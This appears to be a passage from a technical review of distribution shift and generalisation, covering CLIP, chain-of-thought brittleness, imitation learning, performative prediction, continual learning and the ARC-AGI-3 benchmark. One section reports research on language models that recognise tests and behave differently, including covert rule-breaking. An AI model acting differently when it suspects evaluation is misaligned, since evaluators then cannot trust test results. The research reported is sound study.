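Several methods now clearly beat ordinary training, which made CLIP worse on new domains. But CORAL, which tries to find features common to all the domains, still did no better than ordinary training. Many of the successful methods limit how much of its pretraining the network forgets. Teterwak and colleagues used the settings that each method's creators recommended, so the comparison is less even than DomainBed's, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 12 points.

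The last two columns divide the pictures by alignment, which is how close CLIP placed a picture to the text for its correct label before any further training. All methods did much worse on poorly aligned pictures. Some of these pictures are inherently harder, since accuracy falls even when training includes the test domain, which is the upper limit for comparison. But the gap between CLIPood and that limit grows from about 6 points on well-aligned pictures to almost 19 on poorly aligned ones. The researchers conclude that current methods mainly preserve what pretraining has already learned.

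Alignment predicted accuracy much better than a picture's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data did. This is less surprising given that calculating alignment requires the correct label, so it partly measures whether CLIP could already classify the picture. Users therefore cannot use alignment to judge whether CLIP is likely to misclassify a new, unlabelled input.

### Better learning or wider coverage

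CLIP attracted attention because it seemed to be an exception to the linear trend between accuracy on ImageNet photographs and accuracy on other kinds of images. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs lose much of their accuracy on sketches and paintings, but CLIP lost far less than its accuracy on photographs would predict. Researchers call the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds this prediction its effective robustness.

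CLIP differs from earlier classifiers in its loss function, its use of captions and its training data. Experiments in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) ruled out captions, the loss function and the size of the training set as main causes of its robustness, but changing the source of the training pictures had a substantial effect. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause as an open question.

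That leaves two ways the data could help. A great variety of photographs might teach a network to recognise objects in general, so that it can cope with styles it has never seen. Or the data might include many sketches and paintings, in which case the test was never out-of-distribution. Under either explanation the network should do well on sketches, but only under the first should it also do well on a style that is missing from the internet.

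An earlier study had removed pictures that closely resembled the test pictures from CLIP's training data, and the network remained robust. But around 11 million drawings, paintings and similar pictures were still in that training set, as Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, discovered. They set out to remove the styles altogether:

1. They labelled 19,000 pictures from LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures, as natural, rendition (such as a sketch or painting) or ambiguous. They also labelled 1,000 pictures from each of twelve test sets.
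2. They trained classifiers to recognise the styles, and set the thresholds so that 98 percent of the pictures accepted for each style belonged to it.
3. They used these classifiers to extract 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions from about 200 million, and to remove pictures of the wrong style from the test sets.
4. They trained CLIP networks from scratch on different mixtures.

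These are the average accuracies on the cleaned test sets for training sets of equal size:

| 57 million training pictures | Natural test pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the full collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them but kept its accuracy on natural pictures. Having renditions in the training data therefore explains most of its robustness to these styles. The experiment may understate the effect, since a filter with 98 percent precision could have let through about a million pictures that were not natural.

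Better learning seems to contribute too. An accuracy of 17.8 percent is well above chance, and networks trained on more natural pictures needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Training on photographs apparently produces features that make sketches easier to learn, but it cannot replace training on sketches.

The largest of these training sets is still much smaller than the 400 million pairs used to train the original CLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold at larger scales because the relative loss stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million pictures. This is reasonable evidence, although it covers only one kind of shift and one small architecture. For users, wide coverage can be just as good as better learning if their inputs belong to a covered style. However, the experiment undermines the inference from good results on sketches to good results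 on truly unfamiliar inputs.

### Language models with a known training distribution

Researchers can rarely repeat this experiment on a large language model, because developers seldom publish the training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models from scratch on an artificial task to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

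The inputs are short strings of letters, and two operations act on them. F1 moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so HUSP becomes UHFC. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so UHFC becomes HFCU. A problem consists of a string and a sequence of operations, and the model has to write the intermediate string and then the answer.

Models trained on three of the four possible pairs of operations were perfect on new strings with those pairs, but only 0.01 percent of their solutions for the fourth pair were completely correct. When a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 was told to apply F1 twice to HUSP, it correctly wrote UHFC, but then applied F2 and answered HFCU. A model that had learned F1 followed by F2 and had to apply them in the opposite order got all the intermediate steps wrong, but its answers were all right because the order of these two operations does not affect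 the result. With operations whose order does matter, the answers were wrong as well.

The other shifts had similar effects. Models trained on strings of four letters never solved a problem with three or five letters, and tended to still produce four. Models trained on two-step problems failed on problems with one or three steps. Randomly inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the question also lowered accuracy, which fell further as the share of altered symbols grew.

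Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, but some of their tests cannot support this. In the two hardest conditions, the model trains only on F1, then has to apply F2, and succeeds zero percent of the time. Nothing in the training data indicates what F2 means, so no learner could do better except by luck.

The tests with familiar operations are more informative, but their results also depend on how varied the training data is. Although there are 456,976 four-letter strings, a model trained on three pairs of operations has only three examples of how operations combine. Likewise, if every training string has four letters, the rules "apply the operations" and "apply the operations and write four letters" fit the data equally well. When the researchers let the training text vary in effective length, accuracy on other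 lengths improved. Adding about 15 examples of an unseen combination per 100,000 was enough for models to learn it quickly.

They also offer a supporting theorem, which bounds the loss on new data by the training loss, a term for sampling error and a multiple of the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Strings of four and five letters never coincide, so the distance between them is at its maximum of 1, and the bound allows any loss. The proof also applies Hoeffding's inequality to the training loss as though the training sample had not been used to choose the model. The evidence for brittleness therefore comes from the experiments.

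### Whether the small models are representative

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned two existing language models on the task. These tests matter because a small model trained on letter strings may behave quite differently from a large one trained on much of the internet. On an unseen combination of familiar operations, LLaMA3-8B solved 8.5 percent of the problems and Qwen3-14B solved 0.01 percent.

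Size alone therefore does not seem to help. But fine-tuning used about three million examples of one narrow format (24,000 steps of 128 examples each), which may have taught the models to follow the template regardless of what they could do before. The experiment also did not test whether a large model could solve the problems given an explanation of F1 and F2 in ordinary words. Large language models are distinctive mainly for the variety of tasks, lengths and formats in their training data, which the experiment removes. It is good evidence about what narrow training fails to teach, but we can infer little from it about broad training.

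Altered versions of familiar problems test large models more directly. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues built an early example, GSM-Symbolic, by turning 100 primary-school word problems from a popular benchmark into templates and varying the names and numbers. Accuracy fell when they changed the numbers, and it fell by up to 65 percent when they added an irrelevant remark. For example, some models subtracted five from a total number of kiwis when the problem mentioned that five of them were smaller than average. In 2025, Huang and colleagues changed 279 difficult competition problems just enough that the original method no longer worked. Accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini, partly because models applied the original method without checking whether it still worked.

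These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and do not measure the models of 2026. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that a model had memorised the original problem. A high score is also ambiguous, because a developer may have trained the model on thousands of similar variations.

When a company doesn't disclose its training data, outsiders can't tell whether an altered problem is out-of-distribution. Writing new problems after a model's training has ended rules out exact copies, but not familiar types of problem. This matters because CLIP's robustness seemed intact after near-copies of the test pictures were removed from its training data, and only removing all pictures in the same style showed that the robustness came from training on that style.

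### Predicting accuracy under a new shift

If a few models have been tested on labelled examples from the new distribution, the line can predict how accurate others will be. For example, if several classifiers each lose about 0.35 on the probit scale, another classifier with 90 percent accuracy on the original distribution should score about 82 percent on the new one. The size of the loss has to be measured on those labelled examples. Even the two replications by Recht and colleagues produced different losses, and a change in how they selected pictures turned a loss into a gain.

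Without labels from the new distribution, a sensible default is to choose the model with the highest ordinary test accuracy, because the ranking of models by accuracy held under many of the shifts that researchers have measured. Camelyon17 and the reversed cases show that this default can fail badly. The risk is greatest when a network can rely on a shortcut.

Developers can learn more by testing on several sources that contributed nothing to training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that this treats the sources as draws from a distribution over sources. Suppose a developer measures a network's accuracy at 19 hospitals that supplied no training data, using equally large samples. If the next hospital is exchangeable with these, the chance that its measured accuracy is lower than at all 19 is at most 5 percent. With only three hospitals, the chance can be as high as 25 percent, however many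 patients each contributes.

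## Learning in environments that keep changing

A classifier moved from one hospital to another undergoes a single change of distribution. In other uses the distribution keeps changing, so no single test distribution describes all future inputs. This can happen in four ways: the learner's actions may determine which examples it sees, its predictions may alter the events it predicts, the world may drift independently of the learner, or new kinds of situations may keep appearing.

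### Novel and learnable

Researchers call a system open-ended if it goes on producing new kinds of things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define this relative to an observer who watches the system's output and tries to predict it. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's loss on item $T$ after seeing only the first $t$ items. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable:

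$$\text{novel:}\quad\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists\,T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{learnable:}\quad\forall\,t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Novelty means that an observer who stops learning at any point will later meet something harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the past makes any given future item easier to predict.

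An i.i.d. source can never meet this definition. Every item after time $t$ has the same distribution and is independent of what the observer has seen, so all of them are equally hard to predict and the source fails the novelty requirement. Exchangeable sources fail for the same reason. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a television that shows random noise. An observer can learn the noise's statistics, but the images never become more surprising. If someone keeps switching channels at random, the surprises may continue, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

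The definition is broader than the word suggests. Suppose a number goes up or down by 1 at random every second, and at time $t$ an observer predicts that its value at a later time $T$ will be the last value seen. The expected squared error is $T-t$, which grows with $T$ and shrinks as $t$ grows, so this random walk is both novel and learnable, though few people would call it inventive. Hughes and colleagues let the observer's loss function determine what counts as interesting, so the definition alone doesn't separate drift from new kinds of situation.

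Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained on 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world, kept gaining new abilities for about a month before the novelty levelled off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the network, and call AdA finitely open-ended. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places many current systems, such as language models with a lasting memory, on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents.

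### When the learner's actions choose its data

A learner can leave its training distribution even if the world stays the same. In imitation learning, a network learns to copy an expert, for example by steering as a human driver did in recorded trips. The trips may be an i.i.d. sample, and the network may do well on held-out trips. But when the network drives the car itself, a small mistake moves the car towards the edge of the road, where the expert never went. The network has no examples from there, so it is likely to make another mistake.

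In 2010, Ross and Bagnell calculated how much worse a network can do than the expert it imitates. Suppose each step of a trip carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the network disagrees with the expert at a rate of $\varepsilon$ per step on the expert's own trips. Over $T$ steps, the network's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by up to $\varepsilon T^2$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, this limit is 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only the step in which it occurred.

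The worst case is when all the errors fall on the first step. With an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the network could go wrong on the first step of one trip in ten. If it never recovers, it loses 1 at each of the 100 steps on those trips, so the average loss per trip is 10. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps, the average loss is about 5.

DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, collects the missing examples:

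1. Train a network on the expert's trips.
2. Let the network drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add these examples to the training set, retrain and repeat.

The extra cost is then about $u\,\varepsilon T$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With $u=1$ this is 0.1. The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is 10 again. Also, $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations that the learner reaches, which may be harder than the expert's.

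In a kart-racing game, a kart driven by a network trained to copy an expert's laps kept falling off the track. Training on more laps didn't help, because the laps were nearly all alike and seldom included a recovery. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off.

The $\varepsilon T^2$ bound can make plain copying look worse than it is, because longer trips contain more examples. If the network uses the same rule at every step, $n$ trips supply $nT$ examples, and $\varepsilon$ may shrink in proportion to $1/(nT)$. The bound then grows only in proportion to $T$. Foster, Block and Misra proved a result of this kind in 2024 for learners that minimise log loss, provided the set of candidate rules is not too complex.

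Language models have a similar problem. They learn to continue text that people wrote, but when they generate a long answer, most of the text they continue is their own. One form of reinforcement learning trains a model further on its own answers and rewards good ones, which gives it feedback on how it continues its own text.

### Reinforcement learning without a fixed sample

In reinforcement learning there may be no expert to copy. The agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* that the usual theory does not carry over directly, because a uniform bound compares many functions on one fixed distribution, while every change of policy changes the distribution of situations the agent encounters.

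Some analyses of reinforcement learning separate the randomness of the environment from the policy. They treat the environment as a game whose dice are all rolled before it starts. The rolls have a fixed distribution, and once they are known, the course of the game depends only on the policy. Each policy's total reward is therefore a function of an i.i.d. sample of rolls, and ordinary generalisation theory applies. However, the sample size is the number of games, not the number of moves. Lyu and colleagues use this approach to study agents that see images with altered colours or backgrounds at test time. They find that the most important factor in how well these agents generalise is how far the alteration moves the network's internal representation of an image.

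A more immediate difficulty in training is that consecutive moments of a game are nearly identical. If 32 consecutive frames have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the earlier formula for clusters gives an effective sample size of $32/28.9$, or about 1.1. A network trained on frames in order would adjust to the current scene and forget the others. The 2013 Atari program by Mnih and colleagues therefore kept a replay buffer of its most recent million frames and trained on random draws from it. These draws seldom come from the same few seconds, and the program can use each experience many times.

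A replay buffer makes a batch of examples look more like an i.i.d. sample, but the sample comes from a mixture of past policies rather than the current one. The Atari program could still learn from such batches because it learned the value of each action in each situation, and the result of moving left doesn't depend on which policy chose to move left. The buffer may still contain few examples of the situations that the latest policy reaches. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates this mismatch, which arises through ordinary learning, from a change in the environment itself, though both are often called distributional shift.

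Smoothness is also doubtful for value functions, which give the total reward an agent can expect from a situation onwards, usually with later rewards counting less. In a maze, two positions on opposite sides of a thin wall produce almost the same picture, but one may be a single step from the exit and the other 200 steps away. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1 percent, a reward of 1 at the exit is worth 0.99 from one step away and 0.13 from 200 steps away. The value function varies slowly along the path through the maze but jumps at the wall, as in the earlier example of the rolled-up sheet.

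The network's training targets can be even less smooth. In many algorithms they include the network's own estimates of future reward, which have little structure early in training. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, found that training on such targets makes agents prone to memorising individual situations. Networks that had first fitted a rapidly varying target also interpolated badly when she later trained them on a value function. Training a fresh network to copy the finished agent (distillation) helped, presumably because the new network never has to fit the early targets.

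### When predictions change the world

Suppose a traffic service predicts that a road will take $\theta$ minutes. If it predicts a long delay, drivers avoid the road and the delay turns out shorter, so that the average travel time is $60-0.5\,\theta$. A forecast of 60 minutes produces a travel time of 30. The service retrains on the new data and forecasts 30, which produces a travel time of 45. Further retraining produces travel times of 37.5 and then 41.25. The forecasts settle at 40, where the prediction and the travel time agree.

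If drivers react more strongly, retraining makes the forecasts worse. With a travel time of $88-1.2\,\theta$, a forecast of 40 would again be correct, but retraining from a forecast of 50 gives 28, then 54.4, then 22.7, each further from 40 than the last.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named this setting performative prediction in 2020 and found a general condition for retraining to converge. Let $P_\theta$ be the distribution that results when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use, and let $W$ be the average distance between optimally paired examples, as in the smoothness bound for two hospitals. The world responds smoothly if

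$$W(P_\theta,P_{\theta'})\le s\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

for some constant $s$. The loss must curve upwards in $\theta$ at a rate of at least $\gamma$, and its gradient must change at a rate of at most $\beta$ as the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $s\beta/\gamma$, so the models converge if $s<\gamma/\beta$. For the traffic service with loss $\tfrac12(y-\theta)^2$, both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are 1. The error therefore halves in each round when $s=0.5$ and grows when $s=1.2$.

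The smoothness in this theorem refers to how the data change in response to a model, not how labels vary with inputs. The condition on the loss is also hard for neural networks to meet, because their loss usually curves downwards in some directions of the weights. Later work has replaced it with conditions on the network's predictions.

Convergence does not guarantee a good outcome. A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might produce data that are easier to predict. Accuracy may also be the wrong goal. If a bank charges higher interest to customers it expects to default, the higher payments can cause more of them to default, so the predictions are accurate partly because they harmed the customers.

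### Models that recognise a test

A test can misrepresent how a model will behave in later use, even if the tasks are the same, because the model may behave differently when the input suggests a test. Suppose a language model recognizes 90 percent of tests and never does anything harmful in them, but does something harmful in 1 percent of real conversations and of the tests it doesn't recognize. The tests will show a harm rate of about 0.1 percent, a tenth of the real rate, and running more of them won't correct the error.

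In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested whether language models can tell evaluations from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. They gave the models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83. This is the probability that it rated a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. People reached 0.92. Both did better on transcripts in which a model carried out tasks with tools than on ordinary chats.

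A model may be able to recognise a test when asked but not act on that recognition unprompted. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on possibly being tested in about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal representations connected with this suspicion, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in the same year that awareness of being tested reduced covert rule-breaking in OpenAI's reasoning models. These figures are a poor guide to current rates, because all these models have since been superseded and a model can recognise a test without writing that down. But the experiments suggest that recognition can influence behaviour, in which case test results don't reliably predict how a model will behave in later use.

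A developer can try to restore exchangeability by making tests indistinguishable from real use, for example by replaying real conversations. This gets harder as models get better at telling the two apart, much as importance weights become useless when a classifier can easily distinguish two hospitals' X-rays.

### Drift and the ability to keep learning

When the world drifts gradually, old examples lose their value. Suppose a quantity changes by $\delta$ at every step and each measurement has noise of variance $\sigma^2$. An average of the last $n$ measurements lags behind by about $\delta n/2$, so its squared error is roughly

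$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\delta^2n^2}{4}.$$

The squared error is smallest when $n^3=2\sigma^2/\delta^2$. For $\sigma=1$ and $\delta=0.001$, the best window is about 126 measurements, which gives a squared error of about 0.012. Storing more measurements doesn't lower this error unless the learner can also model the drift. Under i.i.d. sampling, a million measurements would reduce it to $10^{-6}$.

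A learner in a changing environment has to keep learning, but Dohare and colleagues reported in 2024 that standard neural networks can gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. They trained a network on thousands of tasks in succession, each requiring it to distinguish two classes of ImageNet pictures. The later tasks were no harder than the earlier ones, yet accuracy fell from as high as 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. Over time, more hidden units stopped responding to any input, the weights grew, and the internal representation became less varied.

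Lyle had found a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where the targets change whenever the agent improves, and called it capacity loss. Ordinary training on one shuffled dataset does not reveal the problem, because the network starts untrained and fits only one target.

Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the loss of plasticity by continually resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values. The random starting weights of a new network seem to help it learn, and gradient descent removes that randomness.

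Networks can also forget what they already know. In 2025, Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then tested it on older general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89 percent when they trained all its weights, but by 11 percent when they updated only a few entries in a special memory layer. They chose entries that the model used much more for the new facts than for other text. The model learned the new facts equally well with both methods.

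Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in the same year that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning for the same improvement on a new task. The amount of forgetting depended mainly on how far training had shifted the model's answers on the new task. Because reinforcement learning selects among answers the model already produces, it tends to find solutions close to the original model.

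Results for one kind of change may not hold for another. Wibowo and colleagues trained three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms in a simple grid world and changed one part of the environment at a time, such as the reward or the effects of actions. The ranking of the algorithms depended on which part had changed. None of the earlier studies they selected for comparison had tested a change in what the agent observes or in how its chosen actions are carried out, so claims of general robustness went beyond the evidence.

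### Whether any fixed sample can be enough

In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning cannot cope with the human world at all. They reason that a learned model works only where its training sample represents later cases. Conversations, markets and societies are complex systems whose possible states and rules keep changing, so they have no stable distribution for a sample to represent. More data therefore improves the description of past cases without guaranteeing that the model will work on later ones.

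The premise about stable distributions is plausible and agrees with the impossibility results for unrelated distributions, but the conclusion needs more support. People also learn from a limited past and still cope with many new situations, so something in the past must carry over. A distribution can change while the relationships that matter stay fixed, as under covariate shift. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no machine can use what carries over for people, and the lack of a representative sample doesn't establish this.

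Javed and Sutton defended a milder view in 2024. Their "big world hypothesis" is that in many problems the environment is vastly larger than the agent, so the agent cannot store the right action for every situation. It must rely on approximations and keep revising them. Revising them can work better than keeping the best fixed approximation, even if the world never changes. For example, suppose a car's speed control stores a single throttle setting. Although the hills on its route are fixed, adjusting the setting on each slope works better than using the best constant setting. On this view, a fixed sample is inadequate because a small agent cannot retain everything in it, so the agent should never stop learning.

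The opposing view is that training can be broad enough to make new situations familiar. This view applies the i.i.d. assumption to tasks rather than to individual examples. If the training tasks are drawn from a wide distribution, a new task is another draw from it, just as an unseen hospital may be exchangeable with those already tested. The network does not need to know the new task in advance if it can work it out from a few observations. Language models can do this from examples in their prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning.

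In 2023, Raventós and colleagues trained transformers to infer a linear relation from examples in the prompt. When training included few different relations, the networks treated every new problem as an instance of one of the training relations. Beyond a certain number of training relations, they inferred new ones almost as well as the standard statistical method. However, the new relations came from the same broad distribution as the training relations, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with a relation of another kind.

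Hughes and colleagues accept part of each position. They doubt that ever larger static datasets will produce open-ended systems, and argue that a system must generate and test its own ideas. But they think pretraining on human data helps by guiding the search toward ideas that people find interesting. They cite AlphaGo as a system that is open-ended within one game. It trained by playing Go against itself and kept finding strategies that surprised experts.

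### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation built to test adaptation to new situations. It consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player is given neither instructions nor a goal, so it has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. To check that two games were really different, the developers tested whether one program could solve both in at most half the combined length of two separate programs.

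Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and the developers kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans solve all the games therefore means that at least two of the ten testers completed each one. The official score comes from private games, which the developers deliberately made harder than the 25 public ones and different in kind.

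A level's score depends on how many actions the player used. If a capable human needs $h$ actions and the model needs $a$, the model scores about $(h/a)^2$, capped slightly above 1, so a model that takes three times as many actions as the human scores about 11 percent. Later levels also count for more. A low score can reflect slow exploration as well as failure, though the best models at the benchmark's release in March 2026 were far from solving the games. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50 percent.

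ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2 percent for that model on 24 July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard test and 99.9 percent on another version. The 62.7 percent is an average over only 55 games. If these were a random sample of similar games, the hold-out bound on the error would be 18 points, which is small compared with the change since March.

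### The dispute over the harness

The two scores for Astra differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. Under the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and shortens the record when it gets too long through a feature called compaction.

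In ARC Prize's early tests, a harness that researchers had designed around three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of another game but left it at 0 on a further one. Scores obtained with such a harness partly measure its designers' knowledge of the benchmark, so ARC Prize announced when it released the benchmark that official results would use no special harness.

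OpenAI objected that the test deprived its models of memory they normally have. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. The model completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder reports that its overall score was 38.3 percent, above the 30.2 percent Claude Opus 5 achieved in the official test. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, acknowledged that using different settings for different companies raises a parity problem, but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes results under both harnesses.

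The Standard harness gives the fairer comparison between companies, while the other harness is closer to how customers use Astra. Retained reasoning and compaction are general features that contain no hints about these games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with an older model's score on the Standard harness, which mixes scores from two different harnesses.

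Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter and no extra reasoning, compared with 62.7 percent on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The same model could infer the rules when it kept its earlier reasoning, so it seems to have lost most of its points on the Standard harness by losing track of what it had worked out. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it also used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to remain weak at efficient exploration even after they could solve the games.

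### What the games leave open

These results count against the claim that networks cannot act sensibly in situations whose rules they have never encountered, but they don't show how familiar the situations were. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers could defeat a test set protected only by secrecy by having a model generate millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or accidentally, with its two earlier benchmarks. When it tested Gemini 3 on one of them, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's code for colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. The Decoder notes that Anthropic did not explain the jump in July, and considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible factors.

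One side in the dispute about open worlds proposes training on generated tasks to make new tasks familiar, though such training would undermine a benchmark of general intelligence. The method still requires someone to foresee roughly what kind of situation will arise and to have a reliable way of checking answers. A program can check answers in a puzzle game, but a new disease or an unprecedented financial crisis meets neither requirement.

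Each game also has fixed rules, a definite goal and a last level, so it stops being novel once a player understands it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had described novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation as demands that real-world tasks also make. After Astra's results, the foundation stressed that the benchmark lacks "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". Both statements can be true, because a test can require the right abilities only briefly. But the second would have been more persuasive if the foundation had stressed it as much before the scores rose.

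Evidence from less game-like tasks is beginning to appear. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, while GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 percent. Anthropic says the model's skill extends to tasks it was not explicitly trained for, but this is the developer's own claim, and it does not rule out training on related data. Astra almost completed ARC-AGI-3 with its memory intact but scored less than half as high as Fable on RoboDojo, so success in one kind of unfamiliar environment is weak evidence of success in another.
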